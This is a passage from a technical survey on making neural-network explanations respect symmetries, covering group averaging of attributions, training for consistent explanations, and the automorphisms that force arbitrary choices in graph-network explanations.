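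## Making explanations respect the symmetry by averaging or training

Group averaging applies an explanation method to many transformed copies of the input and averages the explanations. This can make the results invariant or equivariant even if the method itself lacks the right symmetry, and it doesn't change the network. The alternative is to train the network so that its explanations are consistent across transformed inputs.

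### Averaging explanations that should be invariant

For any explanation $e$, Crabbé and van der Schaar define the averaged explanation

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}e(\rho[g]x).$$

To see that it is invariant, apply it to an input that a symmetry $h$ has already transformed:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(\rho[h]x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g}e(\rho[g]\rho[h]x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g}e(\rho[g\circ h]x).$$

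As $g$ runs through the group, $g\circ h$ equals each symmetry exactly once, because composing with the inverse of $h$ recovers $g$. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order.

The proof requires no assumptions about the explanation method or the network, but Crabbé and van der Schaar say that enforcing invariance only makes sense if the network is invariant. They also note that the average describes the whole orbit, not the single input. For an example-based method, it identifies the training examples most relevant to the orbit. For a concept classifier, it is the share of the orbit in which the classifier detects the concept.

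An averaged concept classifier can be invariant and still wrong on every input. The classifier on the equivariant layer of the toy network $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$ detected "two neighbouring entries are both nonzero" in (1, 2, 0) but not in its two shifted copies. Averaging gives 1/3 for all three inputs, so a majority vote would give "absent" for each, although all three contain the concept. A threshold between 0 and 1/3 would work here, but finding it after averaging requires labelled examples.

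For methods that are linear in the activations, averaging amounts to pooling. The average of the representation similarity scores is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_g h(\rho[g]x)^{\mathsf T}h(x^n)=\bar h(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x^n),$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average of the activations over the group. In the toy example, the scores (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) for the three shifts become (4/3, 4/3). Using a layer after the pooling step gives similar information with one forward pass.

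Crabbé and van der Schaar rank methods that are invariant by design first, averaged methods second and other methods last. They see little benefit in averaging example-based methods, since influence functions and TracIn are already invariant. They consider averaging more useful for concept classifiers, though an invariant layer would also work.

### Averaging attributions

The formula above would ruin a heat map. For the toy network, Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline gives (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) for the three shifts of (1, 2, 0), and their average is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Averaging over cyclic shifts makes every equivariant attribution uniform, because it puts each score at every position once. Under quarter turns, a highlight in one corner of a picture would appear in all four. The averaged maps would have an invariance score of 1, and the uniform map would also have an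 equivariance score of 1, because shifting does not change it.

One must therefore map each attribution back before averaging:

$$e_{\text{eq}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\rho[g]^{-1}\,e(\rho[g]x).$$

The proof of equivariance resembles the previous one. At the input $\rho[h]x$, substitute $k=g\circ h$, so that $\rho[g]^{-1}=\rho[h]\,\rho[k]^{-1}$:

$$e_{\text{eq}}(\rho[h]x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_k\rho[h]\,\rho[k]^{-1}e(\rho[k]x)=\rho[h]\,e_{\text{eq}}(x).$$

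If $e$ is already equivariant, every term equals $e(x)$, so averaging changes nothing. If $e(x)=a(x)+c$, where $a$ is equivariant and $c$ is a fixed pattern that does not depend on $x$, averaging keeps $a(x)$ and replaces $c$ with its average over the group. For cyclic shifts, this average is uniform, so a fixed grid pattern disappears.

The formula holds for every group representation, including rotations that mix coordinates, but the result can be useless. The network in the earlier example outputs the inner product of two points $p$ and $q$ in the plane. At $p=(1,0)$ and $q=(1,1)$, Input×Gradient gives the coordinates of $p$ the scores (1, 0). A half turn changes the sign of every coordinate but leaves the products of input and gradient at (1, 0). Mapping these back gives (−1, 0), which cancels the original scores. Every rotation has a partner that differs from it by a half turn, so averaging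 over all rotations gives zero for every input. Summing each point's coordinate scores before averaging avoids this problem.

### Averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines

For Integrated Gradients on an invariant network, there is a simple description of what group averaging does. Under a permutation representation, the joint identity lets one move each symmetry from the input to the baseline, so the average is

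$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_g\rho[g]^{-1}\,\mathrm{IG}(\rho[g]x;\,\bar x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_g\mathrm{IG}(x;\,\rho[g]\bar x),$$

which is the average attribution over the orbit of the baseline. Group averaging thus turns Integrated Gradients with one baseline into Expected Gradients with an invariant distribution of baselines.

In the toy network, the orbit of the baseline (1, 0, 0) has three members. Another way to get an equivariant explanation is to average these baselines first, which gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and then compute Integrated Gradients once from that average.

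| Baseline | Attribution of (1, 2, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1.5, 2, −1.5) | 2 |
| Average of the three attributions | (1, 1.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.889, 1.389, −0.611) | 1.667 |

The last two rows are both equivariant, but they compare the input with different baselines. The average of the attributions uses a signal with a single spike at an unknown position, and the last row uses a flat signal with the same mean. The two rows differ by 1/9 in every entry, which adds up to 1/3, the network's output for the flat signal. If the baseline is a photograph and the symmetries are cyclic translations, the choice is between averaging the attributions over all translations of the photograph and using a single image filled with its average colour.

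Completeness holds in both cases. Because $f$ has the same value at every point in the baseline's orbit, the averaged attribution still sums to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$. The value of $f$ at the flat baseline is different, so the attribution from that baseline sums to a different total.

The average can hide disagreement among the baselines. The third entry's score of −0.5 comes from two baselines that give it 0 and one that gives it −1.5. Reporting the standard deviation of each score over the group would reveal this without further model evaluations.

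### Cost and sampling

An exact average needs one explanation per symmetry. For a heartbeat with 187 shifts, Integrated Gradients with 200 steps needs 37,400 gradient evaluations. With a zero baseline it needs no averaging, so 200 are enough. Concept classifiers need only 187 forward passes. Clouds of 1,000 points have too many symmetries for an exact average, so one has to sample them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested sampling on concept classifiers for heartbeats and pictures of clothing. For each test input, they drew symmetries at random without replacement and averaged the classifier's outputs over them. The invariance score rose steadily with the number of symmetries and reached 1 when the sample was the whole group. It rose faster for the kernel-based concept activation regions than for the linear concept activation vectors. They advise increasing the sample only until the explanation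 is invariant enough for the purpose.

They do not explain why the regions improve faster, but it may be because the regions' outputs vary less over the orbit. An average over 20 of a heartbeat's 187 shifted copies has a standard error of 0.106 if the classifier detects the concept in half of all the copies, and 0.064 if it detects the concept in 90% of them.

Averaging over a subgroup takes less computation than averaging over the full group, and it still makes an explanation exactly equivariant (or invariant) under the shifts in that subgroup. Since 187 is 11 times 17, the 17 shifts by multiples of 11 form such a subgroup. Averaging over 17 randomly chosen shifts would generally not give exact equivariance or invariance under those shifts.

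The saving is larger if the method already respects part of the group. The earlier occlusion example, with windows of two features and a stride of two, is already equivariant under shifts by two places. Its scores were (2, 2, 0, 0) for the input (1, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) after the input was shifted by one place. Shifting the second map back and averaging the two gives (2, 2, 1, 1). The other two shifts would only repeat these two maps, once shifted back. Occlusion with a stride of one and windows that wrap around gives the same result.

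### Small transformations in vision transformers

*DAVE* applies the averaging formula for attributions to vision transformers, whose heat maps often show a grid pattern because the model divides the picture into patches. Each layer of a transformer has the form $F(X)=L(X)X+B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation that depends on the input, such as mixing the tokens with the current attention weights. The layer's gradient has two parts, the operation $L(X)$ itself and a term for how $L$ changes with the input. DAVE starts from a modified gradient that keeps only the first part. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies a number $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$. The slope of GELU at $z=1$ is 1.083, but DAVE uses only the factor, 0.841.

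Multiplying these operations through all the layers gives a map $W(x)$ with one weight per input value. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the picture and apply a random spatial transformation $\tau$.
2. Compute $W$ for the resulting picture and map it back with $\tau^{-1}$.
3. Repeat this 50 times and average the maps.
4. Multiply the average by the original picture, entry by entry.

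In a formula, with $T=50$,

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x)=\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t^{-1}\,W\big(\tau_t(x+\epsilon_t)\big)\Big)\odot x.$$

Each transformation combines a horizontal flip (half the time), a rotation by up to 20° in either direction and a wrapped translation by up to a tenth of the picture's size. *DAVE* uses this range of rotations because the networks' predicted probabilities change relatively little within it. The noise is stronger than the formula suggests. For standard transformers, the procedure mixes the picture with noise in random proportions, and at the extreme it halves the picture's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87.

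These transformations do not form a group, since two rotations by 15° make one by 30°, which is outside the range. The proof of equivariance fails because it requires $g\circ h$ to run through the same set as $g$. After a picture is rotated by 5°, its average shares 87.5% of its orientations with the average for the original picture. The overlap is 62.5% for a 15° rotation and zero beyond 40°. The averaged map should therefore be nearly equivariant under very small rotations, with no guarantee for larger ones. *DAVE* acknowledges in its appendix that only uniform sampling from a whole group would give an exact projection onto equivariant maps.

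Averaging over only some of the shifts still helps. For the toy network, averaging Integrated Gradients with the baseline (1, 0, 0) over shifts by zero and one place, but not two, raises the equivariance score at (1, 2, 0) from 0.667 to 0.937.

Horizontal flips are an exception in DAVE, because a flip and the identity do form a group, and the procedure applies each with probability 1/2. If the rotations and translations go equally far in both directions, the expected map is exactly equivariant under flips, and the only deviation comes from sampling noise in the 50 draws.

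*DAVE* evaluates the maps with two localization tests on ImageNet. In the grid test, four pictures of different classes form a 2×2 grid, and the score is the share of positive attribution in the quarter that shows the class being explained, with chance level at 25%. The box test measures the share of positive attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

| Network | Grid test, DAVE | Grid test, best other method | Box test, DAVE | Box test, best other method |
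|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 60.2% | 58.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 65.8% | 53.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 82.3% |

Integrated Gradients reached only 32% to 40% on the grid test. When *DAVE* removed pixels from least to most important on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, the predicted probability also fell more slowly with DAVE's ranking than with the other rankings.

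These results are for the complete procedure, so they do not show how much the averaging adds to the modified gradient and the noise. Example pictures of the intermediate stages suggest that averaging removes much of the grid pattern. The results also include no equivariance score, although equivariance is the stated purpose of the averaging.

### A comparison with and without averaging

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests averaging more cleanly, as one option of a new attribution method. The method treats the backward pass through a network as a game between two players. Each path starts at the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is chooses which of the neuron's inputs to visit next, and is more likely to choose one with a larger contribution. Following a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. An input's score is the weight of the paths that arrive there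 on the first player's turn, minus the weight of those that arrive on the second player's turn.

With the standard settings, the game reproduces the αβ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation on ReLU networks. A temperature setting controls how strongly the paths concentrate on the largest contributions. For example, contributions of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the paths at temperature 1, but 90% and 10% at temperature 0.5. In transformers, the method holds the attention weights fixed, much as DAVE does.

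The method can optionally average its maps over 50 transformed copies of the picture to remove the grid pattern. The table compares the standard settings with and without this averaging, on ViT-B/16 and 565 test pictures with exact object outlines. The noise test used only 200 of these pictures.

| Measure | Better if | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution inside the object's outline | higher | 0.509 | 0.520 |
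| Highest-scoring pixels inside the outline | higher | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% of pixels | lower | 6.97 | 7.72 |
| Largest change under small input noise | lower | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| Seconds per picture | lower | 0.10 | 4.93 |

Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how much of the network's output remains. After averaging, the highest-scoring pixels were on the object more often but were less important to the network. Both changes are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, whereas the change in the first row is not. Stability under noise hardly changed. Pixel flipping results may have worsened because the network is actually more sensitive at certain positions in each patch, so removing the pixels that score highest in a map with the grid pattern reduces the output more.

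With settings tuned for localization, the method puts 71.1% of the attribution inside the outline without averaging and 69.8% with it. Both values are higher than those of all competing methods, including DAVE. The two versions also differ in temperature and other settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of averaging. *Playing the Network Backward* does not report equivariance scores alongside these measures, so how much averaging improves equivariance in transformers remains unmeasured.

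### A network with built-in explanations

Another approach is to train the network so that its explanations respect the symmetry, rather than changing the explanations directly. Wang and Wang did this in 2021 with SITE, an image classifier that computes its explanation as part of its prediction. They describe it as the first model to learn transformation-equivariant explanations.

SITE turns a picture $x$ into features $h(x)$ with an ordinary convolutional network. A second network generates a prototype $w_i(x)$ for each class $i$, with the same shape as the features. The score for the class is the inner product $w_i(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x)$, so the entries of the entrywise product $w_i(x)\odot h(x)$ add up exactly to the score. The explanation is this entrywise product, enlarged to the size of the picture.

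During training, SITE applies a random affine transformation $T$ to each picture and minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the usual classification loss for the transformed picture. The second is

$$\lambda\sum_i\ell\big(T^{-1}w_i(Tx),\;h(x^{(i)})\big),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is a random training picture of class $i$, $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. It maps the prototype for the transformed picture back and compares it with the features of an untransformed picture of the class.

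Because $x^{(i)}$ is random, a prototype that perfectly minimizes the second loss would be the average of the features over the class. It would be a fixed template for each class that moves with $T$ but does not otherwise depend on the picture. The classification loss counteracts this to some extent. The second loss also constrains only the prototype. The explanation includes the features $h(x)$ as well, so the explanation is equivariant only if these features move with the picture.

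Wang and Wang claim that SITE is about as accurate as comparable networks without built-in explanations, and they introduced the self-consistency score to show that its explanations are more stable. The explanation accounts exactly for the step from features to prediction, but not for how the convolutional network computes the features, each of which may depend on a large part of the picture.

### Training on consistent evidence

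In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a training method that works with existing architectures. They argue that training a network so that its gradient-based heat maps agree, as earlier methods did, does not necessarily make it use the same evidence, because the heat maps may not show what the network relies on. Their method instead uses LIMA, which searches for important regions by testing how the network's output responds to them.

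LIMA divides a picture into regions and adds them to a blank picture one at a time, each time choosing the region that gives the highest score. The score is higher when the selected regions are enough on their own for the predicted class, when they make the network confident, and when removing them from the full picture lowers the probability of the class. The search ends when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.7.

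The result is an ordered list of regions $r_1^*,\dots,r_k^*$. The training method then flips or otherwise transforms the picture, moves the listed regions with it, and requires the network to favour the same regions in the same order. Let $q_i(r)$ be the score after adding region $r$ to the first $i-1$ regions on the list. The first loss is the average, over all steps $i$ and all competing regions $r$, of

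$$\max\big(0,\;q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big).$$

With a margin $\delta$ of 0.1, a listed region that scores 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.05 if a competitor scores 0.45 and no loss if the competitor scores 0.3. The second loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;0.7-p(S_k)+\delta\big),$$

where $p(S_k)$ is the probability of the class when the network sees only the $k$ listed regions of the transformed picture. Both losses apply only if the network classifies the original picture correctly and confidently and the listed regions cover a small enough area. Other pictures contribute only the usual classification loss.

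The search takes a lot of computation, so Jiao and colleagues use only 16 regions, consider four candidates at a time and apply the new losses once every 20 training steps. One pass through ImageNet then takes 5.4 hours on one processor for ViT-B, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training. They fine-tune a pretrained network for two passes.

The table shows their results on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. GC and CGC are earlier methods that train for consistent heat maps. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as the most important parts of the picture appear. The deletion score measures how much of that probability remains as those parts disappear. Stability is their overlap measure for a picture and its mirror image.

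| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B/16 | GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| ViT-B/16 | CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B/16 | New method | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16 | Baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
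| ViT-L/16 | New method | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

The new method nearly doubled stability on the smaller network and reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on both networks. But the stability measure penalizes large regions, and training also made the regions smaller. On ImageNet, the share of the picture that LIMA highlighted fell from 55% to 31% for ViT-B/16, so part of the gain in stability may come from a smaller penalty rather than better agreement.

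The insertion and deletion scores are also hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. The second loss trains the network to recognize the class from a few regions on a blank background, which is close to what the insertion score measures. Because this training changes the network, better scores show that it depends on fewer regions but do not show that the explanations describe it more accurately than before.

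Accuracy on transformed pictures is more independent evidence. On ImageNet, average accuracy over cropping, rotation, affine distortion and scaling rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network. Accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by 0.12 points for ResNet-50 and 0.30 points for ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B improved only on affine distortion and scaling, and did slightly worse on cropping and rotation. Jiao and colleagues also claim gains under all these transformations for ViT-B/16, but the table they cite contains no such results.

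In that table, ViT-B/16's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rises from 81.44% to 82.58%. Fine-tuning without the new losses already gave 82.15%, so the losses account for at most 0.43 points. The gain was larger on ObjectNet, a dataset of objects in unusual poses and surroundings, where accuracy was 36.55% with ordinary fine-tuning, 39.12% with CGC and 40.87% with the new method.

Requiring the same order of regions, not just the same final set, barely changed accuracy on ordinary pictures but raised it from 45.46% to 53.12% on pictures with added noise.

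### Can averaging or training hide a real asymmetry?

If a network is only approximately invariant, averaging can make its explanations look more symmetric than the network is. For the earlier network $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$, averaging over the swap of the two entries turns the gradient (3, 1) into the misleading (2, 2).

The averaged gradient is a correct description of a different network. For an orthogonal representation, the chain rule gives

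$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_g\rho[g]^{-1}\,\nabla f(\rho[g]x)=\nabla F(x),\qquad F(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_g f(\rho[g]x).$$

The network $F$ averages the predictions for all transformed copies of the input. In the example, it computes $2x_1+2x_2$. The same holds for Integrated Gradients with an invariant baseline under a permutation representation.

This suggests that averaging is legitimate in two cases. The first is when $f$ is exactly invariant. Then $F=f$, and averaging removes only what the explanation method added, such as noise, a fixed occlusion grid or the position of a spike in the baseline. The second is when $f$ is not invariant but its users average its predictions over transformed copies of the input. They are then using $F$, so the averaged explanation is the right one. If they use $f$ itself, the averaged explanation omits part of what the network does. The omitted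 part is the original map minus the averaged map. In the example it is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), which shows that the network gives more weight to the first entry.

*DAVE* defends averaging on different grounds. Grid patterns from the patches look much the same for every picture, so they reveal little about why the network made a particular prediction. That is a good reason to remove them from a heat map meant to locate the relevant object. But pixel-flipping results are worse with averaging, which indicates that it is a poor reason when the purpose is to find which pixels could change the prediction.

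Jiao and colleagues object that correcting only the explanation leaves the network as sensitive to transformations as before, and they regard training as the real solution. But training can hide an asymmetry too, if it uses an explanation that does not register the asymmetry. Consider the network

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_1>x_2,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Its gradient is (1, 1) wherever the two entries differ, so a loss that compares gradients would not penalize the function, even though its output is 4 at (2, 1) and 3 at (1, 2). Ablation with the zero baseline reveals the difference, because the scores are (3, 1) at (2, 1) and (1, 1) at (1, 2), where equivariance requires (1, 3). The example supports the decision of Jiao and colleagues to train with explanations that depend on the network's outputs.

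Their method does not correct every asymmetry, because it skips pictures that the network classifies wrongly or without confidence, and pictures for which the evidence is spread over a large area. The network may be least consistent on these pictures. A network can also learn to satisfy the explanation method used in training. When Jiao and colleagues evaluated localization for ViT-B/16 with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, the share of attribution on the object rose only from 0.740 to 0.750, compared with a rise from 0.551 to 0.683 with LIMA.

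## Explanations of graph networks

Message-passing networks are exactly invariant under renumbering of their nodes, so their gradient-based attributions are equivariant without any averaging or special training. A different problem is that many graphs contain parts the network cannot distinguish, and a short explanation often has to include some of these parts and leave out others.

### Renumbering and automorphisms

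Suppose an attribution method gives each node of a graph a score, and let $e(X,A)$ be the list of scores. Renumbering the nodes with a permutation matrix $P$ should renumber the scores:

$$e(PX,\,PAP^{\mathsf T})=P\,e(X,A).$$

If $P$ is an automorphism, renumbering returns the same graph. This leaves only the weaker condition from the automorphism test, that nodes exchanged by an automorphism must get equal scores within a single explanation. We call this the automorphism condition.

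If a network classifies single nodes, such as the members of a social network, an automorphism matters only if it leaves the explained node in place, because one that moves the node relates the explanations of two different predictions. The automorphism must also rearrange something within the network's reach, which is three steps from the node for a three-layer network. Xu and colleagues give the example of Tree-Grid, a synthetic test graph made of a large tree with small grids attached. The tree has more than $10^{50}$ automorphisms, but almost all of them rearrange branches that don't affect the prediction.

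They illustrate the difficulty with 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group at each end. Without its hydrogens, the molecule has 12 atoms and 12 bonds. For a network that reads the kinds of atoms but not the kinds of bonds, it has 16 automorphisms, since one can independently exchange the two ends of the molecule, the two sides of the ring and the two oxygens in each nitro group. The bonds then form four orbits, shown here with invented scores:

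| Bonds in the orbit | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen to oxygen | 4 | 0.9 |
| Ring to nitrogen | 2 | 0.6 |
| Ring bonds next to a nitro group | 4 | 0.2 |
| The other ring bonds | 2 | 0.2 |

An equivariant method must score both nitro groups equally. However, a top-k explanation with $k=2$ includes only two of the four bonds that score 0.9. If the software takes the first two in its list of edges, both may belong to the same nitro group. A chemist could then conclude that only this group makes the molecule mutagenic, although the network treats both groups identically.

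### Why no rule can avoid the choice

The conflict comes from what people want from a short explanation, so a better way of choosing between tied edges would not resolve it. Here an explanation is a set of edges, and it is valid if it passes some test based on the network's output, such as whether the network still predicts "mutagenic" when it receives only those edges. A valid set is minimal if removing edges from it never leaves another valid set.

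A rule $\Phi$ is single-valued if it names one set for each graph, minimal if that set is a minimal valid one, and symmetry-respecting if renumbering the graph renumbers the set in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove that a rule with all three properties exists for a graph $G$ exactly when $G$ has a minimal valid set that every automorphism maps onto itself.

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose that $\Phi$ has all three properties. Respecting symmetry means that

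$$\Phi(gG)=g\,\Phi(G)$$

for every renumbering $g$. If $g$ is an automorphism, then $gG=G$. The rule names only one set for $G$, so $\Phi(G)=g\,\Phi(G)$. The set $\Phi(G)$ is therefore a minimal valid set that every automorphism maps onto itself.

For the converse, suppose that $E^*$ is a minimal valid set with this property. Let the rule assign $E^*$ to $G$ and $gE^*$ to the renumbered copy $gG$. The set $gE^*$ is minimal and valid there because the network's output does not depend on the numbering. The rule also assigns only one set to each copy. If two renumberings $g$ and $h$ produce the same copy, $gG=hG$, then $h^{-1}g$ is an automorphism of $G$, so it maps $E^*$ onto itself and $gE^*=hE^*$.

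A chain of three identical atoms, $u$–$v$–$w$, shows both outcomes. If the network predicts positive whenever at least one edge is present, the minimal valid sets are $\{uv\}$ and $\{vw\}$. Reversing the chain swaps them, so no rule can have all three properties. If a positive prediction requires both edges, the only minimal valid set is $\{uv,vw\}$, which reversal leaves unchanged, so there is no conflict. The conflict arises when any one of several interchangeable parts is enough for the prediction, as a single nitro group may be.

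One solution is to give up minimality and report the union of $E^*$ and all its images under the automorphisms. This union is still valid if adding edges never makes a valid set invalid, but this condition can fail if some edges count against the prediction. The alternative is to give up naming a single set, and either list all the images separately or pick one uniformly at random.

### When a budget must split an orbit

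Most published explanations are lists of a fixed length $k$, called the budget, rather than minimal valid sets. One test for these lists uses only the scores and the orbits. It assumes that all edges in an orbit have the same score, which is true for any equivariant method.

Let $t$ be the $k$-th highest score, and let $a$ be the number of edges that score more than $t$. Every list of the $k$ best edges contains these $a$ edges and $k-a$ edges that score exactly $t$. The automorphisms map a list onto itself only if it consists of whole orbits, because they can carry an edge to any other edge in its orbit. Such a list therefore exists exactly when $k-a$ is the sum of the sizes of some of the orbits whose edges score $t$.

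For dinitrobenzene with the scores above, the test gives:

| Budget $k$ | Edges above the threshold | Places left | Orbits at the threshold | Must split an orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | one of 4 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | one of 4 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | one of 2 | yes |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | one of 4, one of 2 | no |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | one of 4, one of 2 | yes |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | one of 4, one of 2 | no |

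All the orbits of this molecule have even sizes, so every odd budget splits one, whatever the scores are. A symmetric list exists for a budget of 8, but sorting may miss it by taking only two of the four ring bonds next to the nitro groups. Xu and colleagues checked whether such misses explain the splits that occur in practice. In MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules, 25 had ties between different orbits. The list split an orbit in 165 combinations of molecule and budget, but choosing differently among the tied edges would not have avoided any of these splits.

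The test shows when an arbitrary choice is unavoidable, but not which choices are equivalent. In dinitrobenzene, for example, one list might contain two nitrogen–oxygen bonds from the same nitro group, and another might contain one from each group. No automorphism maps one list to the other, so the network may respond differently to them.

### How often it happens

Earlier work on symmetric networks often ignored symmetric inputs because they occur with probability zero when inputs are continuous. Xu and colleagues found that symmetric inputs are common among graphs.

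| Dataset | Graphs examined | Share with a relevant nontrivial automorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 4,337 | 93.4% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 188 | 100% |
| PROTEINS | 250 | 88.4% |
| BBBP (molecules) | 250 | 70.0% |

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured perfect scores for several methods on the Mutagenicity dataset. A molecule counts as symmetric here even if its only interchangeable atoms are two hydrogens on the same carbon, so a high share of symmetric molecules does not show that the symmetry affects the parts that matter for the prediction. The 25 MUTAG molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups are a more relevant test, because nitro groups are known to matter for mutagenicity. The last three columns of this table give the number of molecules for which the top-k explanation contained exactly one of the two groups.

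| Method | Mean ratio of the two groups' scores | $k=5$ | $k=8$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.67 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

At $k=10$, a budget used in earlier studies of molecules, the Integrated Gradients explanation included only one of two equivalent groups in 6 of 25 molecules (24%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%, because the sample is small. In all six cases, replacing the included group with the other left the network's output unchanged within rounding error. The counts are lower at small budgets because the explanation often contained neither group.

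Depending on the dataset, between 19.5% and 39.8% of the budgets from 1 to 20 allow no symmetric list.

Xu and colleagues checked the test by applying each automorphism to the reported edges and giving the network both the original and the transformed set. The test agreed with the network's outputs in all 21,298 decisions, across three types of graph network, although an appendix lists agreement of only 99.4% to 99.8% for PROTEINS, perhaps because of a stricter rounding tolerance. The mathematics predicts agreement because the networks are exactly invariant, and Xu and colleagues describe this as a consistency check. It shows that rounding and software details do not interfere. Xu and colleagues also verified the combinatorial core of the argument with Lean 4, a program that checks proofs.

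### Perfect stability from array order

The Jaccard index, a common measure of stability between repeated runs, is the size of the intersection of two edge lists divided by the size of their union. If $k=1$ and two edges tie for the highest score, always taking the first in the array gives an index of 1, while choosing at random gives an expected index of 0.5 because two runs agree only half the time. The higher index does not make the edge chosen by array order better justified than the one chosen at random.

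This is why array order got a perfect score in the test described earlier and random choice did not. Reporting whole orbits also got a perfect score, so a perfect stability score does not show whether an explanation respects the symmetry or repeats the same arbitrary choice.

Changing the random seed does not reveal the problem either, because array order does not depend on the seed. Detecting it requires shuffling the rows of the edge list between runs, which leaves the graph unchanged. When Xu and colleagues did this with an equivariant method, the top-k explanation changed for up to 10.6% of the symmetric graphs and for none of the asymmetric ones.

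Hardware and software can also affect which tied edges an explanation keeps. The machine-learning library PyTorch does not guarantee which of several tied elements its top-$k$ function returns, and the result may differ between a CPU and a GPU. The original GNNExplainer code keeps every edge above a threshold, including tied ones, while the version in PyTorch Geometric, a graph library built on PyTorch, keeps only the top $k$.

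### Symmetries that come from ignoring bond types

Whether two atoms are interchangeable depends on what information the network uses. A carboxylic acid group has two oxygens, one double-bonded to the carbon and one single-bonded. If the data leave out hydrogens and the network ignores bond types, it cannot tell these oxygens apart, so an explanation that highlights only one of them suggests a distinction the network cannot make.

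Ignoring bond types can create symmetries that Xu and colleagues call manufactured. Dinitrobenzene has 4 automorphisms if all the ring bonds count as one type, and ignoring bond types raises the number to 16. Across MUTAG, the number rises by a factor of 3.32 on average and 16 at most. On average, 16.2% of a molecule's edges are in an orbit that would split if bond types were taken into account.

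Their main example, the two oxygens of a nitro group, is less convincing as chemistry. The usual structural formula gives one oxygen a double bond and the other a single bond, but in the real group the electrons spread evenly, so the two bonds are equivalent. MUTAG consists of nitro compounds, so part of the effect comes from the notation.

GINE, a network that receives bond types as input, was trained to test whether this information removes the ties. It produced different activations for the two atoms in 99.7% of 360 manufactured pairs in MUTAG, which are interchangeable only when bond types are ignored, and in none of 371 pairs that are interchangeable even when bond types count. The same architecture with a constant in place of the bond types separated no pairs, so the difference came from the bond types rather than the architecture.

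On Mutagenicity, however, GINE separated only 13.9% of the manufactured pairs. One bond type makes up 82.8% of the bonds in that dataset, and Xu and colleagues argue that a network learns to use bond types only if they help with the task. They trained each network once, so some of the difference between the datasets could be due to chance.

A message-passing network can also give the same activations to two nodes that no automorphism exchanges, because its layers collect only limited information about a node's surroundings. Such nodes can still receive different scores. MUTAG has 325 such pairs under the network that ignores bond types, in addition to 731 pairs that automorphisms do exchange. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both gave equal scores to all 731 exchanged pairs, but to only 57.9% and 20.0% of the other 325, respectively. In a three-layer network, a node's activations depend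 on its surroundings up to three steps away, but its gradient depends on surroundings up to six steps away, because it also depends on how the network processes the nodes it influences.

### GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed searching for the important edges by optimization. Their method gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts these weights by gradient descent to minimize

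$$-\log P\big(y\mid A\odot s(M),\,X\big)+\text{penalties},$$

where $y$ is the predicted class, $M$ contains the adjustable numbers and $s$ squeezes each of them into the range from 0 to 1. One penalty grows with the total size of the mask. Another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method discards the edges with low weights.

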